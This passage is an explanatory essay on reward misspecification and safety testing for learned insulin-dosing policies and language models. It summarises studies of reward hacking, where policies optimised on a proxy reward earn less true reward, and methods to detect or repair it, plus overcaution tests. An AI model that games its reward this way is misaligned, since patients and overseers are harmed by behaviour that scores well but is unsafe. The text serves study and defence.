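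Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, adapt DPO for language models by applying nested CVaR or entropic risk at each token. The "risk" in their method, Ra-DPO, is that the model drifts from its reference model, not that it harms someone. Limiting drift can help preserve abilities that training might damage, but if the reference model gives dangerous medical advice, staying close to it preserves that behavior.

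### Too few bad days

A statistical guarantee can fail when the harmful events are missing from the data. Suppose the average cost must be at most 0.5, and a designer tests policy B using 180 days of records. B's true average is 1, so it should fail, but there is a 16% chance that none of the 180 days is bad. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and B passes. The test should approve such a policy at most 5% of the time, but it approves B 16% of the time because the normal approximation doesn't hold for rare, large costs.

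CVaR has the same problem, since the worst 5% of 180 days is only nine days. If all nine are ordinary, the estimate contains no information about anything worse.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that needs no normal approximation, only a known maximum cost. But if B's cost can't exceed 100, the bound falls to 0.5 only after about 60,000 days (164 years) of records without a bad day. Thomas and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler prediction problem. Their algorithm needed about 500,000 data points before it usually returned a solution when it used Hoeffding's inequality, and about 1,500 when it used the t-test.

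Even the most efficient test would need about 177,000 days without a hypoglycaemic coma to show with 95% confidence that comas occur on fewer than one in 59,000 days. Warning events that happen more often, such as time below 54 mg/dL, give a designer more information. The guarantee then covers those events, and it is relevant to comas only to the extent that the events predict them.

### When "No Solution Found" is acceptable

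A strict test will often reject good policies. Thomas and colleagues consider this acceptable when an existing policy can make the decision instead. For example, a person whose current insulin settings work reasonably well can keep them for another month while more data comes in.

The same answer is much less useful for someone newly diagnosed, who has no settings to fall back on, or someone whose needs have changed because of an illness. It can also be harmful if the current settings are causing severe lows. The test compares a new policy with the old one and requires strong evidence before switching, so a dangerous policy can stay in use because there isn't enough data about the alternatives. A doctor should then change the dose without waiting for the algorithm.

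For a language model, the fallback could be an earlier version that has already passed the test, or no release. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might revert to the base model, but that is safe only if the base model itself is safe. In the RAD experiments, the cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses safe.

Developers may also keep training new candidates until one passes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe model, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of approving at least one. Developers can limit this overall risk by dividing the error allowance among the planned attempts, as the diabetes algorithm did with its 27 candidates.

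## Testing whether the trained policy respects the harm

A reward model can agree with raters on nearly every held-out comparison and still produce a dangerous policy. The held-out pairs usually come from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, but a policy search covers many other kinds and tends to select those that the model scores too highly.

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidate policies whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors have the same spread. The winner will score about 4.6 on average, but its true value will be about 2.3. The rest is error, which grows as the search covers more candidates.

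*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses how reward errors affect policy gradient training, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. Errors hardly affect the result when they fall on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces or that score low anyway. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because training can otherwise get stuck on it. The harmful error is giving a bad output a high score, but held-out accuracy counts all of these errors equally.

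### The glucose task of 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine tasks in which they train an agent on one reward, the proxy, and judge it by another, the true reward. In one task, the agent gives insulin to a virtual person with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, it chooses the next dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

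The proxy was a glycaemic risk score based on work by Kovatchev and colleagues. The true reward penalised the expected cost of treatment, to represent a patient who must choose the cheapest plan. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia further than smaller ones but gave more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so the true reward fell as the proxy improved.

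At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The true reward counts the bill for the visit but not the coma itself, so many patients would prefer the proxy. The experiment is still useful evidence that optimising one plausible objective harder can make another worse.

More capable agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine tasks, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In a traffic task, small networks let a car merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed of the other cars. The decline in the glucose task was gradual, but the traffic result means that a small model's safe behaviour is weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same reward will be safe. Pan and colleagues also found that the training reward and the true reward were positively correlated in most tasks, including ones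 where they diverged under optimisation.

### Why a good correlation breaks down

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the glucose task. Their true reward measures the patient's health risk, and their proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

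A reward model that fits the base policy's records well meets this definition. If its mean squared error is at most a share ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. But this holds only for situations the base policy visits, and rare harms make it hard to check even there. Suppose ordinary days vary in value with a standard deviation of 1, a coma lowers a day's value by 1,000, and the model scores ordinary days perfectly but ignores comas. If one day in 59,000 includes a coma, the true correlation is about 0.24. But a sample of 10,000 days has an 84% chance of containing no coma, in which case the measured correlation is 1.

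Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy, with both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy enters situations that are rare under the base policy. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.44 guarantees some true improvement. With χ² = 25, the proxy gain has to exceed 2.2. If the new policy enters situations that the base policy never enters, the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

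They tested this by adding a penalty for departing from the base policy, which imitated a standard insulin controller.

| Glucose policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Proxy, best penalty on unusual situations and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalising unusual doses failed because a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step. Each dose then looks normal while glucose drifts far out of range. Penalising unusual situations instead closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and the one trained on the true reward. For a language model that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent, so the difference matters mainly for policies that act repeatedly.

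The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. The true reward was −164.0 at a strength of 0.0005, −47.5 at 0.01 and −113.3 at 0.05, and only three of the seven strengths tested beat the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which a designer with a real patient could not do.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a reward that someone wrote by hand and adds a learned correction g at every step:

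repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects records from that policy and from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of an expert. Raters compare the two sets of records, and the method refits g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since it mainly provides a contrast.

PBRR adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. If the hand-written reward agrees with the rater, one penalty pulls the learned correction g towards zero on both records. If it disagrees, the other pulls g towards zero only on the record the rater preferred. Suppose the hand-written reward gives the trained policy's night 10 points and the reference night 6, and a nurse prefers the reference night. An ordinary fit could raise the 6 or lower the 10, but PBRR mostly lowers the 10. In a small grid-world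 experiment, an ordinary fit raised the reference policy's score so much that the agent copied its route and stopped exploring. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the raters' answers can eventually override them.

Lowering scores that are too high is the right priority when the worst errors are underestimates of harm. But PBRR can miss errors in how much worse one outcome is than another. If a reward scores a coma below a quiet night, but not far enough below, it already ranks the two as the nurse does, so the first penalty discourages widening the gap. A rater's preference will contradict the reward only if the policy accepts comas in exchange for many small gains and the rater sees one of those records. In the glucose task, each round used 39 records from each policy. If 1% of the trained policy's records included a coma, 68% of rounds would contain none of those records.

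The glucose experiment used the proxy that favours cheap treatment and the true reward that measures health risk. Each episode lasted 20 simulated days, split into three records, and each round took 1,521 comparisons. The results are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds, or 3,042 comparisons, PBRR did substantially better than every other method, including those that learned a reward from scratch or stayed close to the reference policy. Its policy also outperformed the reference policy.

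The first results came from three runs per method. After six more runs per method, PBRR significantly outperformed each of four rival methods in at least one round of the glucose task, and no rival significantly outperformed it once the comparisons had begun. The main plots cut off scores below −1, so they don't show how bad a failed repair can be. The unrepaired proxy would score about −18 based on figures from Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a different reference policy.

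A program, rather than a person, answered all of these comparisons, using the true reward with logistic noise. The experiment therefore shows that PBRR can recover a known objective from informative answers, but not that nurses could supply such answers about records nearly a week long. The program also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which puts about 94% of the weight on the first day of each record, although a real rater would surely care about a coma on day five.

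Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once PBRR's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that raters judge by regret, never make mistakes, and compare every record either policy could produce. The last assumption is the hardest to meet for rare harms.

When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually deteriorated, although the traffic and pandemic rewards held up. To save time, they had used 1.5 million simulated steps per round in the repair, compared with 50 million in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues. They advise training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair.

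### Reading the exchange rates off the model

The easiest check comes before any policy is trained. The designer adds an hour at 54 mg/dL to an ordinary glucose record and notes how far the score falls, then adds hours at 250 mg/dL to the original record until the score falls equally far. The policy will treat that many hours at 250 as equal to one hour at 54, even if the designer intended a different ratio. The same method works for a severe episode.

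The model fails if it puts a severe episode at 40 hours when patients' answers to gambles put it at 2,000. It also fails if refitting with a weaker penalty on large scores changes its figure substantially, because the figure then comes from the fitting procedure rather than the raters.

A designer should repeat the test in different situations. A glucose low at three in the morning may deserve a larger penalty than one at noon, because a sleeping person can't treat it. A large jump in the penalty between 54 and 53 mg/dL has no such justification.

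### Scoring severe cases by band

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on severe cases. If 10 of 10,000 test pairs involve a severe episode, getting all ten wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The test set should contain enough cases from each severity band to report accuracy separately for each band.

Correct ranking within and between the bands isn't enough. The invented figures below show a typical failure, with harm measured in hours at 250 mg/dL.

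| Event | Harm according to patients | Harm according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at 65 mg/dL | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One hour at 50 mg/dL | 4 | 3 |
| Severe episode | 2,000 | 40 |
| Permanent brain injury | 200,000 | 45 |

This model ranks all four events correctly and its scores for the mild ones are close, but its scores level off for the most severe events. Most of the severe cases will have to come from a simulator or from written descriptions that state the outcome.

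### Searching for bad records with good scores

Next, the designer should look for records that the model rates highly but clinicians reject. Some will come from the trained policy. Finding others requires a program that varies meals, exercise, sensor faults and doses in the simulator to search for the highest scores. Clinicians then review the records without seeing the scores.

A single serious rejection requires a repair. A record may score well because a faulty sensor showed normal glucose, or because an unplanned dessert counteracted an insulin overdose. In the task used to test PBRR, every reward after a death is zero, so a record may also score well because the patient died and incurred no further penalties.

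Reviewing random records finds only common faults. If clinicians review 59 random records and approve them all, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of records are bad, which is a very weak standard when the harm is a coma. Automatic detectors don't yet solve this. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

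### Moving the limit and counting events

The designer should also train policies with several penalties or limits and count actual events for each, such as minutes below 54 mg/dL, severe lows and ketoacidosis. A stricter limit should lead to fewer events. If the learned cost falls but the number of severe lows doesn't, the cost model is measuring something other than severe lows. If a small change in the limit causes a large jump in events, the chosen setting is fragile.

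Training time and network size need the same treatment, given what happened with the repaired glucose reward and the traffic agents. The warning sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while harmful events become more frequent. Developers can catch this by testing policies saved throughout training, not just the final one.

### Checking each kind of patient

An average can hide which patients are harmed, so the designer should also count events separately for groups such as people with impaired awareness, small children and people who need very little insulin.

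Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on virtual patients with three types of diabetes in three age groups. Policies that met their safety limits during training often violated them on patients they had not trained on. The researchers then added a *shield*, which predicts the effect of each proposed dose and blocks unsafe doses. It raised time in range by 13 to 14% for two strong algorithms and also lowered the clinical risk score. A shield is a useful second defence, but its predictions can fail for the same unfamiliar patients as the policy.

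### Looking for too much caution

A policy that never gives insulin passes every test for overdoses, so each safety test needs a matching test for undertreatment, with its pass mark set in advance. The ADA committee's goals for time below 54 mg/dL and time above 250 mg/dL could serve as a starting pair, with ketoacidosis counted separately.

An overcautious policy usually produces far less low blood sugar than the limit allows, but more high blood sugar. Difficult scenarios reveal overcaution sooner. For instance, the designer can simulate an infection that raises insulin needs and check whether the policy increases the dose enough. Clinicians can also review records that the cost model classifies as unsafe. If they consider most of them acceptable, the model's threshold is too strict. A language model can be tested similarly with sensitive but legitimate questions, counting frequent refusals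 as failures.

### How many days without an event are enough?

Suppose a severe episode must occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patient-days. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and days were independent, the chance of seeing no episode in n days would be 0.999ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A run of 3,000 days without an episode gives 95% confidence that the daily rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other rates, the number of episode-free days needed is approximately 3 divided by the rate. If an episode occurs, the test needs more data.

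| Episodes observed | Patient-days needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

The designer has to choose the length of the test in advance, because extending it after each episode gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass. A short test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true rate of one episode in 2,000 days, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 days without an episode.

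The limit of 1 severe episode per 1,000 days is lenient. At that rate, about 31% of users would have at least one severe episode a year, compared with 11.7% of the French adults whom Canha and colleagues followed.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because severe episodes cluster in the same people. Suppose 1% of patients have an episode every ten days on average and nobody else has any. The overall rate is still one episode per 1,000 patient-days. But if the 3,000 days come from 100 patients followed for 30 days each, the chance of seeing no episode is 38%, not 5%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 310 patients. Following more people is therefore better than following the same people for longer, and a separate guarantee for any subgroup requires 3,000 days of data from that subgroup.

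### What simulation and past records can show

A simulator can run 3,000 days in an afternoon and include extreme cases that nobody could ethically create in real patients. It is the right place to find gross errors and to compare policies on identical patients. But any upper limit on the rate of events calculated from those days applies only to the simulator. If its equations leave out blocked tubes, alcohol or the loss of warning symptoms, running it for longer won't reveal the harm they cause.

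Past records come from real patients but cover only the doses that clinicians chose. To judge a different policy, researchers have to rely on cases where its doses resemble the recorded ones, or on a model of what would have happened under its doses. If a policy has an 80% chance of matching the clinician at each decision, independently of the others, it matches every decision in only 11% of ten-decision stays. Researchers also can't use the records to test whether the objective is right, because they have to choose a reward to score them with.

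*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* shows how much such estimates can change between datasets. It describes a dosing policy called GLUCOSE, trained on the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 test patients, the policy's estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On 649 patients in an external dataset, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the policy's advantage was 70% smaller. GLUCOSE is still a reasonable candidate for a trial, but the size of any benefit is uncertain.

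### Trials of learned insulin dosing

Randomised trials of learned dosing have begun, with encouraging but limited results. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. A machine-learning system recommended doses for one group, and senior physicians chose them for the other. By the trial's preset standard, glucose control was no worse with the system than with the physicians, and adverse events did not increase.

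*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that hospital patients' time in range over five days was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with physicians. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the system could be slightly worse or considerably better.

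A small crossover trial compared a neural network that controls an insulin pump with an established algorithm. According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the algorithm, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. This is good evidence that a learned controller can match a conventional one in ordinary use, but the network's main advantage was that it needed a sixth of the computation.

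*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes other systems at different stages: a reinforcement learning system for type 2 diabetes that learned from a model of patients, and a voice-based assistant that manages long-acting insulin and was tested in a randomised trial.

Trials of this size can't show whether a policy avoids rare severe harm. If half of the 149 adults used the dosing system for five days, they contributed about 375 patient-days. Seeing no severe episodes in that time would show only that the rate was below about one per 125 patient-days, or nearly three per person per year.
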